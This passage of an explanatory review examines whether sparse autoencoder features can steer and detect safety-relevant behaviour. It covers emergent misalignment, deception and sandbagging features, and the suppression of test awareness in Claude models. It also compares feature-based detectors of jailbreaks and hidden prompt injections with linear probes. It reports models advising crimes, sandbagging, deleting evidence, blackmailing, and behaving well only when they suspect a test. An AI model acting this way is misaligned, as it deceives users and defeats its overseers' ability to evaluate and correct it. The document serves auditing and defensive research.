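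Even this weak correlation between label accuracy and steering fell to about zero when Wang and colleagues looked only at features that steer well. To find them, they turned up each feature and measured how much the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens changed, in either direction. Features chosen this way steered 53% better on average than features chosen by output score. Some of that gain may come from trying several groups of features and keeping the best one for each SAE. The measure doesn't use the labels, so it can find features that have a large effect on the output, but it can't identify which of them do what their labels say.

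For a more specific behaviour, looking at which tokens a feature promotes helps. In *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for features that make a model use a particular reasoning strategy, such as going back to correct a mistake. They listed words typical of each strategy and kept features that strongly promote at least two of those words. In two models, 61% and 52% of these features produced the strategy when turned up, compared with 33% and 27% of the same number of features chosen by how strongly they fire on such words.

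Fang and colleagues also checked whether their features merely make the model produce the right words. When they directly raised the scores of words typical of a strategy, the model used that strategy in 41% of cases on mathematics problems and 49% on science questions, compared with 76% and 87% for their best features. Their conclusion that the features encode the strategies at a deeper level may be too strong, because they steered at the model's last layer, where little or no processing remains before the model picks a token. The features may simply promote a better mix of words than the researchers' list.

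Another method takes less compute because it uses only the SAE's weights. *Look Before You Steer* (Khan, Channawar and colleagues, 2026) took features that are more active on harmful requests than on neutral text, and measured how far each had to be turned up to raise the model's refusal rate on 100 harmful requests by ten percentage points. It compared this with the feature's crowding, which is the average similarity between its decoder direction and the 50 nearest ones. More crowded features tended to need a smaller push, with a rank correlation of −0.55 at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, the strongest result, and about −0.2 in Llama-3.1-8B. The correlation disappeared near the last layers of Gemma-2-2B, and crowded features in Qwen3-8B were, if anything, harder to steer.

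The likely explanation is that turning up a feature also moves the activation along its neighbours. At layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, the average similarity between a feature and its 50 neighbours is about 0.2, so a step of 10 along the feature also moves the activation about 2 along each neighbour. Khan and colleagues found that the neighbours of easily steered features pointed towards refusal 3.4 times as strongly as those of features that were hard to steer. When turning up a crowded feature produces refusals, much of the effect may therefore come from its neighbours, which makes the result weaker evidence about that feature's own label.

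### How well do random features do?

A method for selecting features can appear to work by chance, so a good experiment compares it with random selection. Arad and colleagues discarded the same number of features at random instead of discarding those with low output scores. Averaged over ten draws, this produced no significant improvement. Together with Jørgensen and Hansen's comparison, this is decent evidence that some features steer better than others and that researchers can find them.

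The exact ranking is much less reliable. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, steered with sets of 100 features for tasks such as changing the sentiment of a text. They kept the 50 highest-ranked features and replaced the other 50 with random ones from ranks 51 to 150. Some of the 32 sets they made this way steered better than the original top 100. With 32 attempts, luck might explain a few of these improvements, and all the replacements had fairly high ranks. The experiment therefore shows that the ranking is rough, but not that any random feature would work.

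Liu and colleagues think one reason is that SAEs often split a concept into several similar features, only some of which rank highly. When they added the close neighbours of the top features, success rates rose by up to 4.5 percentage points. If splitting is common, an auditor who turns up a single feature may see only a weak effect even when the feature's label is right.

In a harder test, Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs with some parts held at or near random values. These SAEs matched ordinary ones at making targeted changes to a model's output, so success at changing the output is not strong evidence that the model uses a feature's direction.

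How much an auditor needs a random control depends on the label. A random push is unlikely to make the model write about Beijing in a guide to Alabama, but many different pushes might make it more cautious. In Llama-3.1-8B, all 300 features that Khan and colleagues tested eventually raised the refusal rate by ten points. They had chosen those features for their link to harmful requests, so the effect may be real, but they did not test randomly chosen features. Without that comparison, a rise in refusals is very weak evidence that any one feature's label is correct.

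### What a steering score says about a label

A direction can detect a concept very well and still be nearly useless for steering, so a bad steering score is little evidence that a feature's label is wrong. In AxBench, linear probes detected the concepts almost perfectly (0.940) but steered worse than the SAE features (0.098 against 0.165). Wrong labels don't explain the probes' poor steering, because each probe learned its concept from labelled examples.

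A failed steering test may be only weak evidence that a feature's label is wrong. Arad and colleagues found that about 60% of features have output scores below 0.01. For a rough calculation, suppose an auditor has 100 features, 70 of them with accurate labels, and 60% of features can't push the model towards their concept, whether or not their labels are accurate. Then 42 of the 70 accurately labelled features fail a steering test. If all 30 inaccurately labelled features fail too, 42 of the 72 failures have accurate labels, so a failed test lowers the auditor's confidence in a label only from 70% to 58%.

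Passing a steering test is much more informative than failing one, at least for a specific label and a moderate strength. Jørgensen and Hansen go further and say that successful steering would confirm a feature's true label. It would confirm the feature's effect on the output, but an auditor also needs to know what it means when the feature fires in the unmodified model. A feature that makes the model write about lenses may fire on the word "contact" in a message about customer service. To rely on the label for that purpose, the auditor also needs a detection test using texts that don't share the concept's usual vocabulary.

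The overall AxBench score is the wrong measure for testing a label because it combines whether the concept appeared with whether the answer was still useful. An auditor should look at the concept rating first, but she should also check fluency, since a model that repeats one word endlessly may be broken in a way that reveals little about the concept.

Prompting is usually the best way to control a model at the moment, but it doesn't test whether a feature's label is right. If the bank auditor tells the assistant to withhold information and it does, she learns that it can follow that instruction, but not whether her feature is related to withholding. Prompting can still help check the steering test itself. If the judge can't find the labelled concept even in answers from a model that was told to include it, the label is probably too vague for any steering experiment to confirm.

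## What do steering experiments on safety behaviour show about the model left alone?

Steering shows what a changed model does, but the bank's customers use the unmodified one. When the bank auditor turned her feature up, she learned at most that it can make the assistant vague. To find out whether it is the reason the assistant leaves out fees, she also needs to check whether the feature is active when the unsteered assistant leaves them out. Studies vary a lot in how much they examine unsteered runs.

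### Persona features

The most convincing case concerns emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad example starts to misbehave on unrelated subjects. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, each on 6,000 bad answers of one kind, such as insecure code or wrong health advice. When a user asked the version trained on bad car-maintenance advice for quick ways to make money, it suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

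To find the cause, they used an SAE with 2.1 million features, trained on the middle layer of the base model. The search had three steps:

1. They ran 44 test questions through GPT-4o before and after the bad training, and ranked the features by how much their average strength rose.
2. They steered the original GPT-4o with each of the top 1,000 features, adding 0.4 times the typical length of an activation at every token, and kept the 40 that caused the most misaligned answers.
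3. For each of these they found the highest strength at which no more than 10% of answers were incoherent, and kept the ten features with the strongest effects.

The most effective feature, which Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona" feature, fires on quotations from morally questionable characters. It also fires on jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safety training), especially those that tell the model to play an unscrupulous character. It separates these from harmless prompts with a score of 0.96, where guessing scores 0.5. Turning the feature up made the original GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character. When asked to design a religion, it proposed keeping the followers obedient through fear. Many of the other nine features respond to sarcasm or satire.

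Steering against the feature suppressed misalignment in the badly trained models. Wang and colleagues did this by subtracting a fixed amount of the feature at every token, trying amounts up to 0.75 times the typical length of an activation. This is weaker evidence that the feature caused the misalignment than setting it to zero would have been. Suppose the typical length is 100 and the feature normally contributes 5. Setting the feature to zero removes 5, but subtracting 40 leaves −35, which might push the model towards good behaviour regardless of what caused the bad behaviour.

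Evidence from unsteered models is therefore essential, and here it is fairly good. The rise in the toxic persona feature's activation perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones. This was partly to be expected, because Wang and colleagues had ranked the features by how much their activation rose in nine of the misaligned models. In a more independent experiment, they trained models on mixtures of good and bad answers and found that the feature was already clearly more active when only 5% of the answers were bad. Misalignment on the test questions appeared only at higher shares, by 25% for health advice and by 75% for code.

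Wang and colleagues suggest using the feature as an early warning. But the models trained on 5% bad answers scored zero for misalignment, so an auditor who called them misaligned on that basis would have been wrong by that test. The feature might only indicate that a model has learned from some bad answers. A model trained to cheat on coding problems supports the early-warning view. It also scored zero on the main test, but its toxic persona feature was more active than normal, and other tests found it more prone to deception and to sabotaging oversight.

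Training on bad advice may make this feature more active because that can lower the loss. When Wang and colleagues steered the original GPT-4o towards the toxic persona, it became better at predicting the answers in every set of bad advice and worse at predicting those in almost every set of good advice. They also rewarded versions of another model, o3-mini, for bad answers, and those models sometimes wrote in their reasoning, without any steering, that they were playing a character, such as a "bad boy".

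A single feature still does not fully explain the misbehaviour of the badly trained models, because its mix did not match what any one feature produced. The toxic persona feature led to more illegal recommendations but not to more factual errors, while a sarcasm feature did produce errors.

Wang and colleagues also point out that their case was easy, because they already knew the bad behaviour, had questions that reliably brought it out, and the training that caused it was short and narrow. When they ranked the features using only the training data, without the test questions, the toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features stayed in the top 100, but two of the ten fell out of the top 1,000. An auditor who did not know what to look for could read down such a list, but would have no behaviour to measure when steering.

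The main steering result also appears in models other than GPT-4o. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison on four models with public weights. Steering single features raised the misalignment rate to as much as 62% in aligned models and brought it back to nearly normal in misaligned ones.

### Features for familiar and unfamiliar names

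When chat models don't know the answer to a question, they sometimes refuse and sometimes make one up. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found features that affect which of these happens. They asked Gemma 2 models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They looked for features that fire on known names but not on unknown ones, or the reverse, across all four categories. The best feature for unknown names fires on "Michael Joordan" and the film "20 Angry Men".

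In the 2B chat model, turning up the unknown-name feature made the model refuse nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names. It also made the model refuse to say where LeBron James was born, a question it normally answers correctly. Turning up the known-name feature slightly reduced refusals, and the steered model invented a date of birth for Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist. The effects were smaller in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

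These steering vectors were about twice as long as the activation they were added to. If the vector is at right angles to the activation, it makes up 4/5 of the squared length of what the later layers receive. It would not be surprising if general damage from such a large change made the model refuse to answer. That damage doesn't explain why the two features had opposite effects, but the experiment gives little evidence about what the features do at their ordinary strengths.

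A second experiment avoids this problem. Ferrando and colleagues changed the weights so that no part of the model could write along the unknown-name direction d. If some part would have written the vector v, it now writes

v′ = v − (v · d)d

Since d has length 1, v′ · d = v · d − v · d = 0. Refusals on unknown names fell sharply. This result still comes from a modified model, but the intervention didn't push activations to extreme values, and it reduced a behaviour the model shows without intervention. This is much better evidence that the model ordinarily uses the direction. It doesn't quite establish that the feature is responsible, because removing the component along d can also weaken other features that overlap with d.

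The steered runs also resemble ordinary ones in their attention patterns. Some attention heads, the parts of a layer that copy information from earlier tokens, fetch facts about a name. In ordinary runs, these heads attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Turning up the unknown-name feature reduced their attention to names, even known ones, and turning up the known-name feature increased it.

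Ferrando and colleagues also found a feature that predicts mistakes in an unsteered model. It fires on text about undisclosed or unknown facts, and it separated wrong answers from correct ones with a score of 0.73. This was a different feature in an older model, Gemma 2B, so it cannot confirm the steering results for Gemma 2. But it does show that a feature can help predict an invented answer before the model gives it.

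### Features labelled as deception

Deception is harder to study this way, because a model can represent deception without deceiving anyone. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5, the report on testing published with the model, describes a test in which the model's web search returned planted false stories about Anthropic. The model answered the user without mentioning the stories. Features for planted instructions fired, as did features labelled "holding back one's true thoughts" and "fake explanations". Anthropic concluded that the model internally regarded the omission as a form of concealment.

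That conclusion relies heavily on the labels, and another feature in the same system card gives a reason to be careful with them. This feature, for fraud and deception, fires on descriptions of scams and promotes words such as "fake" and "disguise", but it also fired when users asked the model to play a human character for harmless reasons. Anthropic suggests that the model may have been checking whether the role-play was deceptive, but could not rule out that the model regarded it as deceptive. A simpler possibility is that the feature responds to anyone who takes on a false identity, whatever their intent.

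For these episodes, Anthropic reports which features fired but not the effect of altering them. A further experiment could set the "holding back one's true thoughts" feature to zero and check whether the model then mentions the planted stories. If it did, and zeroing control features had no such effect, the case for concealment would be much stronger. If it didn't, the feature might only respond to someone holding something back, much as the "primary" feature responds to a word without making the model more likely to say it.

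Labels about honesty can mislead. In *Can SAE steering reveal sandbagging?*, researchers told a model to sandbag, or deliberately do badly on a test, and then tried to recover its real ability by turning up features. A feature labelled "The assistant should emphasise accuracy and truthfulness" had no significant effect at any strength they tried, though they had expected it to help. Such a feature may respond to instructions about truth, or affect how the model talks about truth, without making the answers more truthful.

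Features linked to testing have done somewhat better. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, found that steering with them partly uncovered sandbagging in Llama 3.3 70B. But noise is a serious rival explanation. A model told to give wrong answers may do better if steering disrupts its ability to follow that instruction before it disrupts its knowledge, whatever the feature's label. *Can SAE steering reveal sandbagging?* concedes that its features may only have added "more targeted noise".

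### Suppressing the sense of being tested

In audits before release, Anthropic has used steering mainly to deal with evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that behaves well because it has noticed the test may behave worse in real use. This was a serious worry with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In 100 invented scenarios that each tempted it to misbehave, the model called the situation a test more than 80% of the time and never misbehaved.

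Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes an attempt to find out what the model would do if it were unaware of being tested. Anthropic found that several features for fake or fictional content were much more active on misalignment tests in the final model than in an early version. It then suppressed 14 directions, one at a time, by steering against them at every token. Ten were SAE features, with labels such as "Fake or suspicious content" and "Living in a simulation or dream". The other four came from contrasting prompts, for example the difference between activations on "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario".

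Suppressing any of the 14 features made the model mention testing less often. Suppressing some of them also made it misbehave, in at most 8–9% of the scenarios. Steering with ten random features of the same length caused no misbehaviour, so a push of that size was not enough by itself to cause it. The effect varied by test, with misbehaviour rising to a few percent in scenarios about sabotaging research and staying at zero in scenarios about financial crime.

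In one scenario, Sonnet 4.5 plays an AI assistant that has improperly shared a company's techniques with students and can delete the evidence unnoticed. It normally refuses to do so. When Anthropic suppressed a direction for testing, derived from contrasting prompts, the model deleted the files without discussion. Its normal answer had not mentioned testing, so Anthropic takes this as a hint that unspoken awareness of being tested had helped keep the model honest. Anthropic also acknowledges that the steering may simply have made the model reason worse.

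To see whether the features matter without steering, Anthropic used an earlier version of the model, because the final one mentioned testing too often to give enough data. Anthropic sampled ten answers to each of the 100 scenarios. Among answers that did not mention testing, four of the features predicted misbehaviour better than chance, but only weakly. They predicted it even less well when measured on the scenario alone. This result deserves more weight than the steering experiments in explaining why the model normally behaves well, and it suggests that these features account for only a small part of that behaviour.

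Anthropic also had to infer how the unsteered model behaves in real use from how the steered model behaved in a test. The two may differ even if a direction represents test awareness perfectly, because a model that can no longer notice that a story is implausible may not act like one that reads a plausible story. Some directions may also represent more than test awareness. For example, the "Fake or suspicious content" feature promotes the words "fraud" and "suspicious", so a model without it may be slower to notice that a user has bad intentions.

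Anthropic again steered Claude Opus 4.5 with directions from both SAE features and contrasting prompts, and the results were weaker. Suppressing test awareness modestly increased misbehaviour in conversations with an automated auditor, but steering with random features had a similar, smaller effect, so part of the increase came from steering itself. On tests of flattery and of helping to deceive users, some directions made the model behave better, and random features sometimes changed the scores by as much. Some of the directions slightly increased blackmail, while random features did not.

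Anthropic steered Claude Opus 4.6 to suppress its awareness of being tested. It took the steering directions only from contrasting prompts, so the results are not evidence about SAE features. The control directions came from pairs of neutral sentences, such as one about a train arriving at a station and one about it leaving. Steering with one of the four test-awareness directions clearly increased misbehaviour, mostly cooperation with misuse, but blackmail and sabotage stayed near zero. The low blackmail rate doesn't show how the model would act if it had no suspicion, because steering left much of its awareness in place. In the blackmail scenario, the model almost stopped mentioning tests after steering, but an activation oracle, a tool that describes activations in words, still detected unspoken awareness fairly often.

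The increase in misuse could mean that Opus 4.6 is more willing to help with misuse outside tests than in them. Or, as Anthropic suggests, the model may recognise misuse partly by assessing whether a request is a test, in which case it would also do this in real use and behave as well as it does in tests. An auditor could distinguish these explanations without steering by checking whether the direction is as active on harmful requests from real users as on those in the tests.

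For Claude Mythos Preview, the directions again came from contrasting prompts. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, an online summary of that model's system card, suppressing these directions increased cooperation with misuse but had little effect on deception or power-seeking. The steered model still misbehaved less than Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did without steering.

### Can steering manufacture the behaviour it finds?

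Strong steering damages models. In a 2024 experiment, Anthropic found a range of steering strengths that left a model's abilities intact, but outside that range they declined significantly. Some features may have no such range. In *Selectively reducing eval awareness and murder in Gemma 3*, steering with a feature linked to murder brought murderous behaviour close to zero only at strengths that also broke many of the responses. The test-awareness features did not have this problem. A damaged model might fail to follow an instruction or recognise a harmful request, and a judge could record either failure as misalignment.

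Random directions are the usual control, and they are good at ruling out general damage to the model. They are less useful for checking whether a direction encodes something besides its intended concept, because most random features have nothing to do with safety. A stricter control for test awareness would be a direction for a related concept, such as distrust of the user. If suppressing distrust led to just as much misbehaviour, the effect would not be specific to test awareness.

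A dose-response curve, which shows how behaviour changes with steering strength, can help auditors judge whether steering caused misbehaviour by damaging the model. Damage is an unlikely explanation if misbehaviour rises steadily from strengths that the feature reaches by itself while the answers stay coherent, but a likely one if it appears only just before the answers become incoherent. The curve can also reveal that weak and strong activity have different effects. *Split Personality* (bigsnarfdude, 2026), a blog post about the Mythos Preview system card, describes this for features that represent breaking rules, where weak activity can help the model break a rule by bringing the idea to mind. An auditor who steered only at high strength would miss this effect, which is the one that matters in ordinary runs.

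An auditor can also use the curve to estimate roughly how much a feature matters without steering. Suppose that pushing a feature down by 25 units raises misbehaviour from 0 to 8 answers in 100, and that in ordinary runs the feature varies by only 2 units from prompt to prompt. If the effect is proportional, ordinary variation changes misbehaviour by about 8 × 2/25, or 0.6 answers in 100. The feature would then explain very little of what the model does on its own, even though the steering effect is real. If the feature predicts misbehaviour in unsteered runs much better than this estimate implies, it is probably correlated with the real cause, or the effect is not proportional.

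Anthropic treats this kind of work as a check on its behavioural tests, not a replacement for them. In the Sonnet 4.5 system card, it recommends examining a model's internals as a standard part of pre-release testing. It also warns that even a perfect understanding of how a model behaves in contrived tests would not be enough to predict what it does in the real world, and that developers need to watch it act normally in realistic, high-stakes situations.

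## Do detectors built on features catch harmful requests and deception as well as linear probes?

Detection is a simpler test of features than steering because it doesn't require altering the model. But an auditor can do it without an SAE by training a linear probe on the raw activations. Features are only worth the extra work if they detect something better than the probe does or provide information the probe can't.

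### The harmful-intent study

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team published the best-known comparison, *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*. Nobody has a list of a language model's true concepts to check an SAE against, so they looked for a practical task where good features should help. They chose to detect harmful user requests in the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, using activations from layer 20, where probes worked most reliably.

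The team labeled requests as harmful based on what the user wanted, whether or not the model complied. The harmful examples came from HarmBench, a public collection of dangerous requests, and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions. A detector could do well on these by detecting alarming words, so the team made both kinds harder. They added jailbreaks to some harmful requests and put alarming text inside harmless tasks, for example by asking how many words the text contained.

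This gave 4,046 training examples and 1,014 validation examples of the same kind. The out-of-distribution test used another 3,850 examples from other collections, including one of harmless requests that sound toxic and that models often refuse by mistake. The jailbreaks and harmless tasks were also new. For example, the training tasks included counting words, while the test tasks included repeating a text in capitals and listing synonyms for its key words.

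The team scored detectors by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which AxBench also used for detection. The curve shows the share of harmful requests a detector catches and the share of harmless ones it wrongly flags as its cut-off moves from strict to lenient. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Subtracting the AUROC from 1 gives the average share of harmless requests that the detector scores above a harmful one, which is 1 in 1,000 at 0.999 and 50 in 1,000 at 0.95.

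The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training and validation examples and 0.999 on the out-of-distribution test, so features had almost no room to do better.

### One feature, a few features, and the whole reconstruction

The best single feature did much worse than the linear probe and couldn't fit even the training examples. Smith and colleagues first used SAEs from Gemma Scope, Google's public collection for Gemma 2. Google had trained these on ordinary text formatted as user messages, with no real conversations, so they might have lacked features for what happens in a chat.

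To make the comparison fairer, the team trained the SAEs further on chats. This closed about half the gap to the linear probe, and in some cases the best single feature did nearly as well as the probe. The team saw no clear difference when they trained SAEs from scratch on chats alone, reset some features so that they could learn something new, or added the probe's own prompts to the SAE's training text. They suspect that their measurements may have been too noisy to reveal small improvements.

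They then let the classifier use between 2 and 50 features, chosen either by how much each feature's average strength differed between harmful and harmless requests or with a regression that penalises each additional feature. Five or more features largely closed the gap, and about 20 were enough to fit the training examples. But these feature probes lost more accuracy on the out-of-distribution test than the linear probe did, the opposite of what the team predicted.

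A third experiment removed the limit on the number of features. Smith and colleagues trained an ordinary linear probe on the reconstruction x̂ instead of the activation x. Performance fell by at most 0.0024 on familiar examples, but on the out-of-distribution test it fell by 0.048 with the original SAE and by 0.039 with one trained further on chats. With the original SAE, roughly 50 in 1,000 harmless requests would score higher than a typical harmful one, compared with 1 in 1,000 for a probe on the raw activations. They conclude that some of the relevant information gets lost in the reconstruction error.

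All these comparisons slightly favour the linear probe, because the team had first used features to clean the data. One of the best features for separating harmful from harmless examples fired on question marks, since only the harmless examples contained questions and all the harmful ones were commands. The team removed this and other formatting differences before the final comparison. Otherwise, the linear probe would presumably have learned them too and done worse on new data.

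### Why the team had expected features to win

Smith and colleagues distinguish three things a detector can learn. Noise is an accident of the particular training examples. A spurious correlation, like the question marks, holds across data like the training data but not elsewhere. The true signal holds everywhere. Both kinds of probe were nearly perfect on the validation examples, so noise wasn't the problem. The linear probe must have relied more on the true signal and less on spurious correlations than the probe built on features did.

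They had expected the reverse because they thought harmful intent was a fairly simple combination of a few concepts, such as danger, violence and profanity. A good SAE would have a feature, or a small group of features, for each concept. A probe limited to a few features should then use these instead of the many weak patterns that happen to accompany harm in the training data. A linear probe can give weight to all of those patterns.

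They offer four explanations for why this didn't happen:

- Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE wouldn't help a sparse probe.
- The SAE may have learned the right concepts, but not cleanly.
- The SAE may have no features for some of the concepts, so the probe has to approximate them with others.
- The SAE may represent spurious patterns as well as it represents the true signal, so a sparse probe has no reason to prefer the signal.

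The team guesses that the cause is a mix of these. Some of its results suggest unclean or missing concepts. Training the SAE further on chats improved the single-feature probes, and the complexity of harmful intent can't explain that because the concept stayed the same. The loss from using the reconstruction also suggests that something is missing. Better SAEs could fix both problems, but they wouldn't help if harmful intent is a complicated idea or depends on the labellers' values. The team points out, though, that it would be odd for a linear probe to generalise so well to a concept with no clear definition.

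### Comparisons on deception, biology and moderation

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, tried feature probes in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025). Smith and colleagues report that linear probes on raw activations did better there too. Auditors worry more about deception than about harmful requests, because a model that deceives may give no sign of it in its answers.

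An earlier comparison at Anthropic slightly favored features. In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues (2024) trained detectors for prompts about biological weapons. They trained on synthetic prompts and tested on several other synthetic sets and one human-written set. For each prompt, they used either the last token alone or each feature's highest strength at any token (max-pooling). With max-pooling, features matched or slightly outperformed raw activations on the synthetic sets. On the human-written set, raw activations were slightly ahead in Claude 3 Sonnet.

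The difference was clearest on prompts translated into languages such as Korean and Hebrew, or encoded in base64, which turns text into a string of letters and digits. The feature detector scored 0.96 on these prompts and the raw detector 0.90, which means that, on average, 4% of harmless prompts ranked above a harmful one with the feature detector and 10% with the raw detector. The raw detector also classified a harmless question about the after-effects of pneumonia differently when it was rewritten in text-message shorthand, while the feature detector did not.

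This test gave features more advantages than DeepMind's did. The SAE was trained on text with extra biology, and the detector could use all the features instead of at most 50. Max-pooling also seems to matter less for harmful intent. Smith and colleagues found that it helped only a little, perhaps because Gemma collects the relevant information at the token that ends the user's message. Bricken and colleagues ask readers to treat their results as preliminary.

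They also trained a detector on the reconstruction error alone, and it did about as well as detectors trained on features or on raw activations. Shrinkage may be the reason, since it leaves a little of every firing feature in the error. A feature detector's good score therefore doesn't mean the SAE has captured everything relevant. Where feature detectors did worse, adding the error as an extra input closed the gap.

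Features were easier to understand, though. Bricken and colleagues built a small decision tree that used only three features, which represented dangerous pathogens, turning something into an aerosol, and keeping a pathogen alive. Decision trees detected harmful prompts less well than the full classifiers, but an auditor can read such a tree and see which harmful requests it would miss.

OpenAI got a better result for features on a version of GPT-4o. In *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) used 2,610 passages that experts had labelled for content such as harassment and violence. Their SAE had about 512,000 features, and its training data included chats. Their detectors typically used the 1,000 features whose average strength differed most between the two classes. With max-pooling, these detectors beat linear probes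 on raw activations. But when there is enough compute to run the model again, Tillman and Mossing recommend a method that needs no SAE. They ask the model a question, such as whether the passage contains violence, and train a linear probe on the activations that follow the question.

Features also did well in a commercial project to detect personal data, a simpler target than deception. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) describes detectors for names, addresses and other private details in messages to a Japanese company's AI agents. To protect customers, the detectors were trained on synthetic messages and then applied to real ones. Detectors built on features generalized to the real messages much better than those built on raw activations. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it had an interest in this outcome, but it also reports that features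 had no advantage on English-only text.

Goodfire suggests several reasons why its result differs from DeepMind's. Its test data may have differed more from its training data, much of the text was in Japanese, and the detector judged each token rather than the whole prompt. Its SAE was also smaller relative to its model than most, with 8 features per activation dimension instead of the more usual 32. An SAE with more features tends to split a concept among several of them, and a detector trained on few examples may learn only some of those features.

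### Comparisons from 2026

The broadest recent comparison, *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026), covers attacks on models through their prompts, including jailbreaks and instructions hidden in emails or documents. It uses about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious, from 18 data sets. Fomin trained each detector on all the data sets but one and tested it on the one left out. In these tests, a linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B scored an AUROC of 0.912, and a detector with access to all the SAE's features scored 0.838. The probe scored 0.996 when the training and test prompts came from the same data sets.

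Detectors built on features came closer to matching those built on raw activations on Llama-3.3-70B, and did better than them on Gemma-3-27B. The table shows the share of prompts each detector classified correctly in data sets it was not trained on.

| Model | Raw activations | SAE features |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 81.8% | 74.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 83.0% | 81.2% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 68.3% | 76.2% |

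About 5 of the 7 percentage points between the detectors on Llama-3.1-8B come from one data set of 15,000 prompts with instructions hidden in emails, code and tables. The raw detector got 63.1% of these prompts right, against 26.1% for the feature detector. The feature detector was ahead on nine of the 17 data sets in the final comparison (Fomin merged two of the original 18), though usually by a small margin. The detectors use different layers, but that doesn't explain the gap, because a linear probe at the SAE's own layer did just as well as the one in the table.

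The features' lead on Gemma-3-27B also calls for some caution, because a better cut-off for the raw detector might shrink or reverse it. The raw detector classified far fewer prompts correctly there than on Llama-3.1-8B, yet its AUROC was higher, at 0.920. It evidently ranked the prompts well but had its cut-off in the wrong place for the new data.

Fomin also found some support for DeepMind's suspicion that features represent spurious patterns just as well as real ones. His classifiers correctly identified which data set a prompt came from 96.6% of the time with features and 86.4% with raw activations from the same layer. Among the 50 features with the largest weights in his attack detectors, 28% on Llama-3.1-8B and 44% on Gemma-3-27B lost at least half their weight when he left out a particular data set. Yet removing these features barely changed the results because other features replaced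 them, so they reflect the problem but perhaps don't cause it.

For deception, whether either detector works now matters more than which is better. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) compared detectors built on raw activations with detectors built on SAE features from the same layer of Gemma-2-27B. They trained the detectors on 1,000 examples from a data set of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations, and tested them on four other kinds of lie. To get a rough ceiling, shown in the last column of the table, they asked the model whether its last response had been deceptive and trained a new probe on the resulting raw activations, using half of the test examples.

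| Kind of lie (AUROC) | Raw activations | SAE features | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claiming, for example, to be human | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| Denying knowledge of the user's gender | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.77 |
| Choosing a wrong answer to a hazardous question | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| Denying knowledge of a hazardous task | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.79 |

Detectors built on features did about as well as those built on raw activations, or slightly worse, but both scored near or below chance on every kind of lie except the first. A score of 0.31 means the detector usually scored honest answers higher than lies. The ceiling for features was almost the same as for raw activations, so the SAE had kept most of the information. The detectors had learned something about their training lies that didn't carry over. An auditor who switched from features to a linear probe would have gained very little.

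Linear probes are now good enough for serious use against harmful requests. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), which describes a defence that Anthropic designed for production, reports a linear probe that reads all the layers of Claude Sonnet 4 at once. On about 7,000 exchanges in which people tried to extract information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the probe was almost as hard to fool as a separate classifier based on a whole language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. Combining a probe with a small classifier worked best.

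The gap between SAE-based detectors and linear probes now looks smaller than it did in March 2025, and its size depends on the model. But the detectors in the 2026 comparisons had access to all of the SAE's features. An auditor who relies on one feature with a promising label is doing what DeepMind's single-feature probes did, and none of these later results shows that such probes now match linear probes.

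### Would a perfect SAE have won?

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, thinks the harmful-intent study provides little evidence about SAEs. In an exchange with its authors, he argued that even an SAE that split activations perfectly into understandable features, with nothing missing, might not produce sparse probes that generalise better than linear probes. On this view, the study found that classifiers don't generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts. That finding would be about classification and would leave open whether the features are real.

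A small calculation supports him. Suppose an SAE is perfect and harmful requests raise each of 100 independent features by 0.3 standard deviations. A probe that adds up k of them has

AUROC = Φ(0.3√k / √2)

where Φ(t) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below t standard deviations. One feature gives 0.58, five give 0.68, twenty give 0.83 and all hundred give 0.98. The sparse probe loses badly although every feature is exactly right.

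DeepMind's result doesn't quite fit this explanation, because a handful of features was nearly enough on examples like the training data and fell short only on new kinds of examples. But even a perfect SAE could produce that pattern. If most of the harmful training requests were about violence, for example, a sparse probe would use the features for violence and miss a request about fraud.

Marks's argument doesn't apply to the reconstruction experiment. A perfect SAE has no reconstruction error, so a linear probe on x̂ would score the same as one on x. With the real SAEs, probes on x̂ scored 0.039 to 0.048 lower than probes on x on the out-of-distribution test. This is better evidence against these SAEs than the sparse probe results, but it doesn't show exactly what went wrong. The reconstruction may have dropped information about the new prompts, or the probe may have learned a direction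 that worked only on the old ones. Training a probe directly on reconstructions of the new prompts would help distinguish these explanations.

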